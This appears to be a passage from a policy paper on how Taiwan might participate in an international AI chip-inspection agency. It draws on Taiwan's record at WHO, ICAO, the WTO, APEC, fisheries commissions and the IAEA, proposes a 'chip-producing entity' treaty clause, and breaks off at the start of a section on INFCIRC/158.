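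The leak strengthened critics who thought that Taipei had conceded too much. One of them, identified by his surname, Chiang, in the Taipei Times that month, argued that no country had blamed Taiwan for rejecting the 2005 memorandum, because Beijing was the side trying to change the status quo. He said that the KMT had in effect accepted the memorandum by accepting observer status arranged with China's involvement, so other organisations could now offer Taiwan the same "WHO model" and blame Taipei if it refused. The same concern would apply to an AI agency, because a formula that Taipei accepts there could become the standard offer everywhere else.

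In January 2016 Tsai Ing-wen of the Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) won the presidency. The DPP denies that the two sides reached any consensus in 1992. WHO's invitation that year came in May, two weeks before the inauguration, and was the first to cite Resolution 2758 and the one-China principle. Tsai's health minister attended anyway. In her inaugural address, Tsai acknowledged the 1992 talks as a historical fact but did not endorse the consensus, and Beijing suspended official communication with Taipei. WHO has not invited Taiwan since 2016.

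In May 2020, Steven Solomon, a WHO legal officer, explained on behalf of the secretariat that directors-general invite observers only when members clearly support it, and that members now disagreed about Taiwan. In practice, this gives Beijing a near-veto, because its objection, backed by friendly governments, is enough to show disagreement. Taiwan's allies can ask the assembly to decide instead, but they have never had enough votes.

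The World Health Assembly again met without Taiwan in May 2026. Taiwan's foreign minister later thanked Guatemala's health minister for speaking up for the island there, according to CNA's *瓜地馬拉衛生部長訪台 感謝台灣長期協助* (2026). In September a Taiwanese magazine published what it described as internal Chinese diplomatic documents about the meeting. They suggest that Beijing drafted letters opposing Taiwan's participation, along with arguments to put to WHO, and had officials of friendly governments sign them, according to SETN's *中共密件揭金權／封鎖台灣參與世衛有劇本 密件揭中共備稿、友邦照簽* (2026). The preparations began weeks before the assembly opened, according to 胡 (2026) in *中國阻台參與WHA替友邦「寫好論述」？*. Both reports rely on the magazine, and both call the documents only "suspected". Governments often draft joint letters for their partners, so even if the documents are genuine, they would show only organised lobbying.

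### The International Civil Aviation Organization

ICAO sets the technical standards for civil aviation and holds an assembly every three years. Taiwan has a practical interest in its work because controllers in Taipei manage a large block of airspace, the Taipei Flight Information Region, which handled more than 1.5 million flights a year before the Covid-19 pandemic.

In July 2013 the United States enacted a law instructing the State Department to seek observer status for Taiwan at ICAO. Instead, the president of ICAO's Council, Roberto Kobeh González, invited the head of Taiwan's civil aviation authority to the September assembly as a personal guest, under the name "Chinese Taipei". The delegation could attend and hold meetings on the sidelines, but the invitation gave Taiwan no status that would carry over to the next assembly.

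The next assembly met in September 2016, four months after Tsai took office, and Taiwan received no invitation. An ICAO spokesman said that the organisation followed the UN's one-China policy and that there were no arrangements like those of 2013. Taiwan also missed the assemblies of 2019, 2022 and 2025. It had not been invited in 2010 either, although Ma was already president, and a single invitation is little evidence of whether the arrangement would have lasted.

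Taiwan gets aviation safety information without being a member of ICAO. ICAO sells its standards to the public, and Taiwan's regulator applies them as if Taiwan were a member. American and other foreign regulators pass on documents and advice, as do aircraft manufacturers and airline associations. Taipei's controllers exchange flight data every day with those in neighbouring regions, because aircraft could not otherwise cross the boundaries safely. Taipei objects that information arrives late or incomplete, and that Taiwan has no part in drafting standards it has to follow.

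### Beijing's condition and how it enforces it

China Daily, a state newspaper, cites Taiwan's years as a WHO observer and its ICAO invitation, both of which Beijing accepted, as examples of what is possible within the one-China principle after consultations between the two sides. It blames the DPP for destroying the basis for these arrangements by refusing to acknowledge the 1992 Consensus. Beijing's condition for participation therefore concerns what the government in Taipei says about its relationship with China, not health or aviation.

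The timing fits this account better than the alternatives. Having a KMT president was not enough to secure an invitation, because Taiwan's first bids for observer status failed in the late 1990s under Lee Teng-hui, also of the KMT, who described relations with Beijing as those between two states. A change of leadership at WHO did not cause the break either, because Chan, whom China had nominated, invited Taiwan every year from 2009 to 2016 and then stopped in 2017.

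For the third premise, this means that Beijing can accept official Taiwanese participation in a UN agency, but only while Taiwan's government accepts the 1992 consensus, which can change with an election. Lai Ching-te, the DPP president who took office in 2024, rejects the consensus, as Tsai did. An AI agency that copied the WHO arrangement would either have no Taiwanese participation under Lai or risk losing it after a later election. A health meeting can go ahead without one of its observers, but a count of AI chips that stopped whenever the DPP won the presidency would have a gap of at least four years.

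Beijing enforces the condition partly through votes. Few governments sided with Taiwan in 2004 and 2007, when they had to choose openly. Fewer supported membership in 2007 than observer status in 2004, which suggests that some governments distinguish between the two. The United States, for example, voted for observer status but opposed the membership application.

Financial influence probably matters less. China is now the largest contributor of assessed (mandatory) dues to WHO, according to The Star's *Can China fill funding and leadership gaps after America quit the WHO?* (2026). But the United States was the largest contributor in 2017, when the invitations stopped, and could not get them restored. The United States has since left WHO, and Taiwan has lost its most powerful supporter among the members.

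Secretariats can exclude Taiwan without a vote, because they decide whom to invite, how long an invitation lasts and whether a request has to go through Beijing. They sometimes go further than the rules require. In January 2020, for example, ICAO staff blocked Twitter users, including US congressional aides, who had criticised Taiwan's exclusion.

Naming rules extend the dispute to organisations with no governmental role. In 2020 and 2021 China blocked the Wikimedia Foundation, the American charity behind Wikipedia, from becoming an observer at the World Intellectual Property Organization, citing the foundation's affiliate in Taiwan. China could raise the same objection if an AI agency invited a Taiwanese chipmaker, or an industry association with "Taiwan" in its name, to its meetings.

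Chen (Wilson Center, 2023) argues that Beijing wants the one-China principle to pass for a general principle of law. If it did, that and Taiwan's lack of access to dispute-resolution institutions could help Beijing present a war over the island as an internal matter. On that reasoning, even a minor precedent at an AI agency, such as the label it uses for Taiwan, would have some value to either side.

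American law gives Taiwan limited help. The Heritage Foundation (2024), a conservative think tank that favours a larger role for Taiwan, cites the Taiwan Relations Act's provision on international organisations, under which Washington's switch of recognition to Beijing is not a reason to support expelling Taiwan from "continued membership" in any of them. That wording protects existing memberships, so it would not oblige American negotiators to insist on a seat for Taiwan in a new AI agency.

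### WAICO

The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Premier Li Qiang proposed in 2025, gave Beijing the chance to shape an AI body from the start. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, with UN Secretary-General António Guterres present. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that WAICO will be an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in the city. The signatories included Russia, Brazil, Serbia and ten African countries, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026).

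WAICO is still being set up. On 6 November, China's legislature approved the agreement to establish it (Beijing Daily, *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定*, 2026). China was the first country to do so, and WAICO had 38 founding members by then (曹 and 孙, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, 2026).

SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting, lists 37 of these members and summarises the agreement in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. None of the 37 has diplomatic relations with Taipei. The United States, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands are missing, so China is the only member with a major role in making advanced AI chips or the machines that produce them.

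According to SESEC, any state may join WAICO. The Council, its decision-making body, may grant observer status to any non-member state or intergovernmental organisation. Neither rule settles whether Taiwan counts as a state. When the UN Secretary-General is the depositary of a treaty open to "all states", the Secretary-General follows the General Assembly's practice on doubtful cases. On that basis, Ban Ki-moon rejected Taiwan's ratification of the women's rights convention in 2007. In WAICO, governments that all recognise Beijing would make the decision.

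The observer rule would be just as hard for Taiwan to use. Taiwan is not an intergovernmental organisation, so the Council would have to admit it as a "non-member state", the description Beijing is least likely to accept. SESEC mentions no category for territories or other entities that are not states. The Council could improvise one, as WHO did, or allow individual Taiwanese experts into the working groups it may set up. Experts travelling to Shanghai would have to enter on the permit Beijing issues to residents of Taiwan, because China does not accept Taiwanese passports.

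WAICO is weak evidence of what Beijing would demand from an agency with inspectors. SESEC describes WAICO's priorities as training and technical help for developing countries, matching AI suppliers with users, and supporting the UN's work. None of this requires counting the chips made in Hsinchu, so Beijing gave up nothing by choosing rules that exclude Taiwan. At an agency that inspected chip production, the same rules would deprive China of information about the chips that American companies buy.

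### The UN's AI panel and dialogue

The UN has set up two AI bodies, one of which is in principle open to a Taiwanese scientist. The General Assembly created that body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025 to assess research on AI's risks and benefits. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General nominates them after an open call and the Assembly appoints them, with no more than two from any one nationality or affiliation.

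These rules do not require a candidate's government to be a UN member. But the UN classes Taiwan as a province of China, so a Taiwanese member would probably take one of China's two places. The Assembly vote would also give Beijing a chance to object. Members serve in a personal capacity, so no one has to decide whom a scientist represents, but the panel still has to record each member's nationality.

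Members of an earlier group, the Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, also took part as individuals and did not represent their organisations, according to the United Nations' *治理人工智能，助力造福人类* (2024). The publication carries a standard notice that the names it uses imply no opinion on the legal status of any territory. An AI agency could attach a similar notice to its inspection reports, although decades of such notices have not ended the arguments over what the UN calls Taiwan.

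The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the Assembly created with the same resolution, is mainly a meeting of governments, but companies, universities and civil society groups can also contribute. Taiwanese organisations might be able to take part this way. Attending in person may be harder, because guards at UN sites in Geneva and New York have turned away visitors who showed Taiwanese passports.

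A scientist on a panel can contribute research on chip security or explain how a fab works. But advice given in a personal capacity does not bind TSMC or the authorities in Taipei, and neither UN body has inspection powers. Taiwanese participation in these bodies would therefore not give a chip-counting agency the access it needs.

### What exclusion has cost

Beijing argues that Taiwan's exclusion harms nobody. It says it passes on outbreak information and approves Taiwanese experts for WHO's technical meetings, and that the DPP uses health as a pretext to seek recognition. Taipei replies that Beijing cannot speak for Taiwan's people, either on health or at the UN. Taiwan's supporters want it included in more than WHO's yearly assembly. *Taiwan is an indispensable partner in the global health network* (2024), republished by the Pacific Islands News Association, calls for Taiwan's inclusion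 in all of WHO's meetings, mechanisms and activities.

Taiwan's foreign ministry says Taiwan applied to attend 187 WHO technical meetings between 2009 and 2019 and received invitations to 57, about 30 per cent. Taiwan was an observer at the World Health Assembly for most of those years, so observer status did not guarantee entry to the technical meetings. The figures do not show how much Taiwan would have learned at the other 130 meetings.

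The clearest case of delay came during the 2003 SARS epidemic. Taiwan identified its first cases in mid-March, but WHO's experts did not arrive until 3 May, about seven weeks later. By then infections had spread through hospitals in Taipei, and the epidemic eventually killed dozens of people on the island. American specialists had come to help in March, and nobody can say how many deaths an earlier WHO visit would have prevented.

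The Covid-19 pandemic is harder to use as evidence of harm. On 31 December 2019 Taiwan's disease control centre emailed WHO about pneumonia cases in Wuhan, using the contact point created in 2009. Taipei says the email implied transmission between people and that WHO ignored it, whereas WHO says the email did not mention such transmission. Taiwan recorded only seven Covid deaths in 2020, one of the lowest rates in the world. It might have done well despite its exclusion, but the low death rate makes it difficult to show that exclusion did Taiwan itself much harm. The email also shows that WHO and Taipei still had a working channel more than two years after Taiwan lost the observer seat.

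In aviation, exclusion has mostly meant inconvenience and lost influence for Taiwan. Taiwanese investigators attributed the two fatal TransAsia Airways crashes of 2014 and 2015 mainly to crew errors, not to missing information from ICAO. The dispute over M503, a flight route near the middle of the Taiwan Strait, better illustrates the effects of exclusion. When China opened the route to northbound traffic in January 2018 without Taipei's agreement, Taiwan had no seat at ICAO from which to object. Taiwan responded by withholding approval for 176 extra holiday flights by two Chinese airlines. Beijing might have opened the route even if Taiwan had been a member.

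Excluding Taiwan from an AI agency the way WHO does would deny Taiwan a say in the rules and leave the agency without information about most of the world's AI chip production. WHO and ICAO mainly send information to governments, and Taiwan can get much of it from friendly governments or published documents. An agency that counted chips would need information from Taiwan, which the other members could not get from a third country.

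## Participation without statehood: trade, APEC and fisheries

Taiwan is a full member, alongside China, of the World Trade Organization (WTO), Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) and several commissions that manage fish stocks. Taiwan has kept these seats under presidents whom Beijing refuses to talk to, which it could not do at the World Health Organization. Each body admits members under a category that leaves open whether they are states, but the bodies differ in how far they can bind Taiwan and check what it does.

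### The WTO's separate customs territory

The Marrakesh Agreement, which founded the WTO, allows any state to join, as well as any separate customs territory (an area with its own tariffs and trade rules) "possessing full autonomy in the conduct of its external commercial relations". Taiwan meets this test because Taipei sets the tariffs and runs the customs service, so its eligibility doesn't depend on whether it is a state. The category comes from the 1947 General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), on which the WTO builds. Hong Kong used it to join GATT in 1986, while still a British colony, with Britain as its sponsor.

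Taipei could not accept Beijing as a sponsor, so it applied on its own behalf in January 1990 as the "Separate Customs Territory of Taiwan, Penghu, Kinmen and Matsu", after the main islands it governs. The name describes the area where Taipei administers customs and implies neither a claim to the mainland nor independence. WTO documents usually shorten it to "Chinese Taipei".

In September 1992, the chairman of GATT's council announced that many governments agreed with Beijing that Taiwan should not enter before the People's Republic, so the council would adopt China's terms first. He added that the titles of Taiwan's representatives would have no implications for sovereignty. Taiwan then had to wait nine more years for China to finish negotiating. A WTO ministerial conference in Doha approved China's terms on 10 November 2001 and Taiwan's the next day. China became a member that December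 and Taiwan on 1 January 2002.

An AI agency could let China join before Taiwan, as the WTO did, but a long delay in admitting Taiwan would do more damage. World trade could continue under other rules while Taiwan waited to join the WTO, whereas each month without inspectors in Taiwan's fabs would add to the number of uncounted chips.

Taiwan has the same rights in the WTO as any other member, including a vote, seats on the committees and the right to bring complaints. A note to the Marrakesh Agreement extends the word "country" to separate customs territories, so the drafters did not have to rewrite every rule. Taiwan has used the dispute system against larger economies. In 2016 a panel largely upheld its complaint about Canadian duties on steel pipe, and in 2023 another panel found that India had charged excessive tariffs on some of its electronics.

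WTO rules also apply between Beijing and Taipei. Each could have refused to apply them to the other when they joined, but neither did. The rules have given Taiwan limited protection. When China stopped importing Taiwanese pineapples and other fruit in 2021, Taipei objected in a WTO committee but did not take the case to a panel. The WTO has had no working appeals body since December 2019, so a government that loses a case can block the ruling by appealing it.

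Taiwan's WTO membership shows that it can accept binding obligations that apply in its own territory, in an organisation to which Beijing belongs. But the WTO has no inspectors and relies on members to notice a breach and complain. An AI agency could not wait for a member to notice that a few boxes of chip dies were missing.

### APEC's member economies

APEC is a forum whose members make voluntary commitments on trade and economic policy. It calls its 21 members "economies", which avoids the question of statehood. It began in 1989 without China, Taiwan or Hong Kong. The Taipei Times attributes their absence to the dispute over sovereignty, disagreement about the terms of admission, and the Tiananmen massacre that year.

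South Korea, the host for 1991, brokered China and Taiwan's entry into APEC over nine rounds of talks, mostly by dealing with each side separately. *Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) 1991* (1991), a British government file, contains a negotiator's account of the last round, in which Korean officials shuttled between delegations in separate rooms of the same hotel, trying to settle what to call Taiwan and who could represent it. The parties settled on "Chinese Taipei" instead of Taiwanese proposals that implied sovereignty. Any Taiwanese official except the foreign minister or vice foreign minister could lead the delegation, and lower-ranking foreign ministry staff could attend as members.

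Beijing and Taipei signed different memoranda. According to Taiwan News, Taiwan's foreign ministry says Taipei's memorandum promises participation on an equal basis and never mentions "one China". In Beijing's memorandum, APEC was "taking note of" the one-China principle. Each government can therefore cite its own document at home. The joint statement of the Seoul meeting in November 1991, where all three newcomers took part, lists "Chinese Taipei" between Singapore and Thailand, where "Taipei" would fall alphabetically (APEC (1991)).

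The Korean compromise did not cover presidents, because APEC held its first leaders' summit only in 1993. Taiwan's presidents have never attended one. They normally send former officials or business executives to avoid political problems, according to Reuters' *Taiwan's APEC envoy says he will speak with other members* (2026). Beijing has not applied a consistent standard to these envoys. When it hosted the 2001 summit in Shanghai, it notified Taipei by fax and rejected the chosen envoy, Li Yuan-tsu, so Taiwan stayed away (謝, *中國以電郵邀台出席APEC峰會 外交部表達嚴正抗議*, 2026). In 2008, after Ma Ying-jeou took office, Beijing accepted Lien Chan, a former vice president like Li, at the summit in Peru.

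### Shenzhen, 2026

The 2026 APEC summit in Shenzhen was the first China had hosted since it suspended official communication with Taipei in 2016. The two governments still held 17 rounds of talks on Taiwan's participation between November 2024 and the end of the summit, according to a Taiwanese official cited in webindia123's *Taiwan flags improper treatment by China during APEC meetings* (2026).

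Beijing emailed Taiwan its APEC invitation, using the agreed name "Chinese Taipei". Taiwan's foreign minister protested because a deputy head of Beijing's Taiwan Affairs Office had delivered the 2014 invitation by hand, but he said that Taiwan would attend anyway. 魯 (2026), in *一封電郵寄達的APEC邀請函*, points out that APEC's hosting guidelines ask for formal invitations at least eight weeks ahead and do not require hand delivery. He argues that one cannot say whether the email was discriminatory without knowing how Beijing invited the other leaders.

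A spokesperson for Beijing's Taiwan Affairs Office also said publicly that Taiwan could attend if it followed the one-China principle, the APEC memorandum and established practice (Global Times' *Taiwan region can attend APEC meeting by following one-China principle* (2026)). The foreign ministry repeated this a week later. In response, President Lai Ching-te said that Taiwan was taking part on an "equal basis", and his office rejected unilateral political conditions (AsiaOne's *Taiwan is taking part in APEC China summit on an 'equal basis'* (2026)). As reported, Beijing did not ask Lai in either statement to accept the 1992 Consensus, its condition for a seat at the World Health Assembly.

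Lai's envoy was Stan Shih, founder of the computer maker Acer. *APEC峰會今登場 施振榮與習近平、蒲亭握手致意* (許, 2026) reports that a Chinese foreign ministry official met him at the airport, after Taipei had asked Beijing not to tie the visit to cross-strait relations. Sending a foreign ministry official was a small concession, since Beijing normally leaves dealings with Taiwan to the Taiwan Affairs Office. Shih shook hands with Xi Jinping and sat between Thailand and Singapore, where the 1991 list had placed Taiwan.

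China treated Taiwan unevenly at the lower-level meetings. More than 400 Taiwanese representatives travelled to China for APEC events during the year. In September, Labour Minister Hung Sun-han went to Nanjing, the first visit to China by a minister in Lai's government (The Straits Times, *Taiwan minister makes rare trip to China for APEC event*, 2026). He said afterwards that Taiwan had the same rights there as other members (Focus Taiwan, *Labor minister says no 'downgrading' at China APEC meeting*, 2026). But that same month Beijing cited political reasons for keeping Economics Minister Kung Ming-hsin out of a meeting on small businesses in Guangzhou. Taiwan's membership had not changed between the two meetings, but Beijing could exclude Kung because it controlled entry to the country. An AI agency with Taiwanese members would therefore do better to meet outside China.

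Taiwan also took part in APEC's work on AI. Its deputy digital minister, Hou Yi-hsiu, led a delegation to the digital and AI ministerial meeting in Chengdu in July, according to 中央社's *數發部出席APEC數位及AI部長會議 盼深化區域合作* (2026). The ministers adopted a joint statement on promoting digital technology and AI (Xinhua's *APEC ministerial meeting adopts Chengdu Statement on digital technologies, AI* (2026)). At the summit, Shih raised the misuse of AI and whether people would keep control of it. He also said that AI depended on a resilient chip supply chain, which Taiwan would help support, according to EconoTimes' *Taiwan's APEC Envoy Calls for Human Judgment in AI Development* (2026).

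Beijing can therefore attend an intergovernmental meeting on AI with officials of a DPP government, even on Chinese soil. This weakens the third premise of the argument, that any official relation with Taipei is unacceptable to Beijing. But APEC requires very little of its members, who do not have to open factories to inspectors or hand over records. One Taiwanese scholar dismissed the summit's ceremony, remarking that "substance was hollow" (EconoTimes' *Taiwan Keeps APEC Seat as Scholars Warn of Great-Power Exclusion* (2026)).

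### The fishing entity

Fisheries commissions regulate a Taiwanese industry far more closely. Taiwan has one of the world's largest fleets catching tuna on the high seas, the waters beyond any country's jurisdiction. Catch limits that excluded this fleet would have failed, so other governments needed a way to bind it. The term they needed came from the UN Fish Stocks Agreement of 1995, which extends its rules to "other fishing entities" whose vessels fish on the high seas but does not define a fishing entity.

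The Western and Central Pacific Fisheries Commission, which manages the world's largest tuna fishery, offers a form of membership to a "fishing entity". Under the first annex to the commission's 2000 convention, a fishing entity can agree to be bound by the convention's regime by delivering a written instrument to the depositary, the government that keeps the treaty's documents. The agreement takes effect thirty days after delivery. The entity then has the convention's obligations and takes part in decisions, but it does not become a "contracting party", the term for the states that have joined. It can withdraw on a year's notice. The annex limits these provisions to the purposes of the convention, so nobody can cite them as recognition elsewhere.

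New Zealand is the depositary of the fisheries treaty, so Taiwan's instrument does not have to pass through the UN Secretary-General. China abstained when negotiators adopted the text in 2000. China and Taiwan both joined in late 2004, with Taiwan using the name "Chinese Taipei".

The commission tries to decide by consensus. If that fails, most questions of substance need a three-quarters majority in each of two groups, one for members of the Pacific Islands Forum Fisheries Agency and one for all other members. China and Taiwan are both in the second group. One or two votes against a proposal in either group cannot defeat it, so neither Beijing nor Taipei can block such a measure alone. Decisions that divide up the catch, however, require consensus. Only contracting parties can supply the commission's chair.

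Since 2006 the commission has had a procedure that lets inspectors from one member board another member's fishing vessel on the high seas and check its licence, gear, catch and records. If they find a serious violation, they report it to "the authorities of the fishing vessel", a phrase that covers Taipei without calling it a state. Those authorities then investigate or let the inspectors continue. The procedure applies between a contracting party and a fishing entity only if the contracting party notifies the commission that it should. Beijing and Taipei can therefore both belong to the scheme without their coastguards boarding each other's fishing boats. China's coastguard registered ships for the scheme in 2024, but they cannot board Taiwanese vessels under it unless Beijing gives that notification.

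Contracting parties can take disputes with each other to international courts, but some, such as the International Court of Justice, hear cases only between states. If a dispute involves a fishing entity, either side can instead demand final and binding arbitration under the rules of the Permanent Court of Arbitration, which has long handled cases involving non-state parties.

Fisheries bodies have also punished Taiwan. In 2005 the commission for Atlantic tuna, to which China belongs, cut Taiwan's quota for bigeye tuna by about 70 per cent after finding that Taiwanese vessels had disguised where they caught their fish. Although Taiwan has no vote in the commission, it tightened its controls and paid owners to scrap more than a hundred vessels. It had a strong reason to comply, because foreign buyers could refuse the fish.

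Taiwanese vessels also catch tuna in the Indian Ocean, but the Indian Ocean Tuna Commission, which manages the fishery there, was set up under the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. Only states and certain organisations of states can join it, and Taiwanese officials attend as "invited experts". The fleet and the fish are much the same as in the Pacific, and the main difference is the link to the UN. This suggests that the founders of an AI agency could include Taiwan more easily if they kept the agency outside the UN system.

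### What made the arrangements possible

The table compares the terms on which Taiwan entered the three bodies.

| | WTO | APEC | Western and Central Pacific Fisheries Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main terms settled | 1992 (order of entry), 2001 (trade terms) | 1991 | 2000 |
| Taiwan's entry | January 2002 | November 1991 | Late 2004 |
| Subject | Trade | Economic cooperation | Tuna and other migratory fish |
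| Category | Separate customs territory | Member economy | Fishing entity |
| Taiwan's name | Separate Customs Territory of Taiwan, Penghu, Kinmen and Matsu | Chinese Taipei | Chinese Taipei |
| Binding force | Binding rules, with rulings and trade retaliation | Voluntary commitments | Binding rules, with inspection at sea and arbitration |
| Cross-strait relations at entry | DPP president, formal dialogue suspended | KMT president, first semi-official contacts | DPP president, formal dialogue suspended |

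Taiwan did not need good relations with Beijing to join the WTO or the fisheries commission. It joined both under Chen Shui-bian, a DPP president who did not accept the 1992 Consensus. In 2004, the year Taiwan entered the fisheries commission, the World Health Assembly refused to discuss its request for observer status.

Beijing had reason to compromise because it wanted to join the WTO and APEC, and it entered each before Taiwan or at the same time. Other governments also wanted Taiwan inside because they traded with it or competed with its fishing fleet. The WTO, APEC and the fisheries body are all outside the UN system, where Beijing relies on Resolution 2758. These conditions occurred together, so three cases cannot show which mattered most.

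An AI agency could reproduce most of these conditions. Its other members would need Taiwan for the chip count, its founders could keep the agency outside the UN, and China could join before Taiwan. It is uncertain whether Beijing would want to join an AI agency as much as it wanted to join the WTO.

### A chip-producing entity clause

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues contains no clause that would let Taiwan adhere without signing. In plain words, a clause for a "chip-producing entity", adapted mainly from the fisheries annex, might read as follows.

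1. **Who may use it.** An entity may use this clause if its authorities license and inspect factories that make AI chips covered by the treaty, and if it has not joined as a state.
2. **How it joins.** The entity delivers a written instrument to the depositary government, agreeing to be bound by the treaty's rules. The instrument takes effect after thirty days.
3. **What it must do.** The entity declares its production, admits the agency's inspectors to its factories, protects them in their work, makes companies open their records and punishes false declarations under its own law.
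4. **What it may do.** Its delegates attend, speak and vote when the agency decides on rules for chip production. Only states may chair the agency or amend the treaty.
5. **What others call it.** The agency uses one name for the entity, which the founders agree before the treaty opens for signature.
6. **Who inspects.** Inspectors work for the agency and not for any member government. The entity may refuse a particular inspector but not the inspection.
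7. **How disputes end.** Either side may take a dispute to binding arbitration.
8. **How it leaves.** The entity may withdraw after a year's notice. Inspections continue until the year is over.
9. **What the clause does not do.** It applies only for the purposes of the treaty and does not affect any claim to statehood or territory.

Items 2, 7 and 9 follow the fisheries annex closely. The standing right to participate, set out in item 4, matters as much as the vote because Taiwan would not need a new invitation every year. A vote would be awkward in the consensus-based Executive Council that Scher and colleagues propose, since it would give Taipei a veto over Beijing. The founders could avoid this by limiting Taiwan's vote to a technical committee, or by adopting the fisheries rule that one or two objections cannot defeat a proposal.

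Items 3 and 6 go further than any of the three precedents. The fisheries commission's inspectors board vessels on the high seas, outside any state's territory, but an inspector in Hsinchu would be on land that Beijing claims. The WTO's rules apply there, but the WTO does not send inspectors. A chip clause would have to combine WTO-style duties with fisheries-style inspections, which Beijing has accepted for Taiwan only separately.

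Beijing would also object to item 1, and could argue that its own signature already covers Taiwan's factories, making the clause unnecessary. The fisheries annex largely avoids this problem because it defines an entity by its vessels. Chip factories do not move, so the founders would need a separate understanding that no other government's signature covers them.

The notice period in item 8 needs more care for chips than for fish. The foundry in the earlier example would make more than five million working dies in a year. If inspections stopped on the day Taipei gave notice, it could build up a very large uncounted stock before its obligations expired. Even if inspections continued through that year, the agency would lose track of chips made afterwards unless members had agreed in advance what to do about them.

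### Beijing's harder line since 2016

One objection is that Beijing would not agree to these terms today. All three sets date from 1991 to 2001, when China was weaker and wanted to join bodies that others controlled. Since 2016, Beijing has ended Taiwan's participation in the World Health Assembly and the International Civil Aviation Organization's assembly.

The Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership, a Pacific trade pact, is open to any state or separate customs territory, as the WTO is. It is therefore a direct test of whether that wording is still enough to let Taiwan join. Taiwan applied in September 2021 under its WTO name, six days after China. Beijing opposed the application, although it had accepted the same name and category at the WTO for almost twenty years. By the end of 2025, the pact's members had not opened accession talks with either applicant.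 China's application has other problems, including its support for state-owned companies, so Taiwan's status does not explain the whole delay, but belonging to an eligible category was clearly not enough to get Taiwan in.

Beijing has sometimes accepted Taiwan's participation in international bodies under DPP presidents. It let Taiwan use its existing APEC membership in 2026, even while denouncing President Lai as a separatist. In 2019 both China and Taiwan joined the Southern Indian Ocean Fisheries Agreement, Taiwan as a "participating fishing entity". Taiwan gained this new seat three years after official communication with Beijing broke off. The agreement had provided for fishing entities since 2006, however, and few people outside the fishing industry follow its work.

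Beijing thus appears more willing to tolerate Taiwan keeping an existing seat, or gaining one in a minor body under an old formula, than gaining a new seat in a prominent body. A chip-producing entity clause would need a new category in a body that every major government was watching. The founders could improve its chances by keeping as close as possible to wording Beijing has already accepted, including the name "Chinese Taipei". But Taipei might then refuse, because Lai's government would have to defend the name to voters in a new setting.

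### Security instead of trade or fish

An AI agency would also deal with security, where Beijing has more reason to object. A territory can plausibly manage tariffs and tuna quotas without being a state. Hong Kong, for instance, has its own WTO seat, although Beijing runs its defence and foreign affairs. By contrast, a promise to limit a technology with military uses looks like an arms control commitment, which governments normally make on behalf of states. If Taipei made such a promise by delivering its own instrument, Beijing could see it as a claim to the powers it denies Taiwan.

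The boundary between trade and security is less clear for chips. Taiwan already restricts exports of sensitive technology through its trade authorities, which in 2025 added the Chinese companies Huawei and SMIC to their control list. It applies these restrictions under its own law, without a seat in the groups of governments that coordinate such controls. An AI agency could describe Taiwan's duties as licensing, record-keeping and factory inspection, and leave any limits on the military use of AI to the states that sign the treaty.

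That description might make the clause easier for Beijing to accept, but it would not remove Taipei's security concerns. China's military operates around Taiwan every day, and TSMC's production records would be valuable to it. A fisheries convention shows Beijing how much tuna Taiwanese boats have caught, whereas an AI treaty might reveal how many chips each fab can make and which American companies are buying them. Taipei would probably insist that the agency's staff keep the detailed records confidential and give members only totals, which Beijing might not trust because it could not check them.

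## Inspection without recognition: nuclear safeguards in Taiwan

Unlike the WTO and the fisheries commissions, the IAEA deals with weapons and sends inspectors into Taiwan. It has worked there for more than fifty years, including over forty with China as a member. This arrangement is the strongest evidence against the third premise, that Beijing rejects any official relation with Taipei. It is also the model for Scher and colleagues' suggestion that Taiwan adhere to an AI treaty without signing it.

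Taipei signed its nuclear agreements as the government of the Republic of China, years before Beijing joined the IAEA. When Beijing joined, it asked the agency to make its relationship with Taiwan "non-governmental", and the inspections continued. An AI agency could expect the same treatment only if Beijing would accept a new arrangement of this kind, rather than just tolerate an existing one as it did at the IAEA.

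### The agreements behind the inspections

Safeguards are the IAEA's system for checking that nuclear material and equipment are not used for military purposes. Operators keep accounts of their material, governments report the totals, and inspectors compare the reports with what they find on site. Most countries accept safeguards on all their nuclear material because the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 requires it. Taiwan's agreements follow an older model, supplier-based inspection, which covers particular items. A supplier provides a reactor or fuel on condition that somebody may check how the buyer uses it, so the right to inspect does not depend on the buyer's membership of a treaty.

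The United States at first did its own inspections of what it had supplied to Taiwan, under a 1955 agreement on civil nuclear cooperation. In September 1964 the two governments and the IAEA signed an agreement that transferred the inspections to the agency. On 6 December 1971 they replaced it with INFCIRC/158, which still applies and is reproduced in *The Text of a Safeguards Transfer Agreement Relating to a Bilateral Agreement* (IAEA, 1972). Taiwan's regulator, the Nuclear Safety Commission, confuses the two agreements on its web page *IAEA*, which dates INFCIRC/158 to 1964. The date matters because Taipei still held China's seat at the United Nations in 1964 but had lost it by December 1971, when the IAEA and the United States nonetheless signed with "the Government of the Republic of China".

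A separate agreement, INFCIRC/133, covers a research reactor that Taipei bought from a Canadian supplier, along with its fuel and heavy water. According to *The Text of a Safeguards Agreement* (IAEA, 1969), only the IAEA and Taipei are parties. Canada may notify the IAEA of shipments but has no inspection rights under it. The IAEA's *Conclusion of safeguards agreements, additional protocols and small quantities protocols* (2015) lists both agreements as the basis for safeguards in "Taiwan, China".

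| Agreement | Parties | What it covers | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1964 agreement | IAEA, Taipei, Washington | Items supplied under the 1955 cooperation agreement | INFCIRC/158 replaced it in 1971 |
| INFCIRC/133 (October 1969) | IAEA, Taipei | The Canadian research reactor and its material | When safeguards on the reactor and its material end |
| INFCIRC/158 (December 1971) | IAEA, Taipei, Washington | American-supplied items, and nuclear material made or processed with them | With the American cooperation agreement, or on six months' notice |

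### How INFCIRC/158 works

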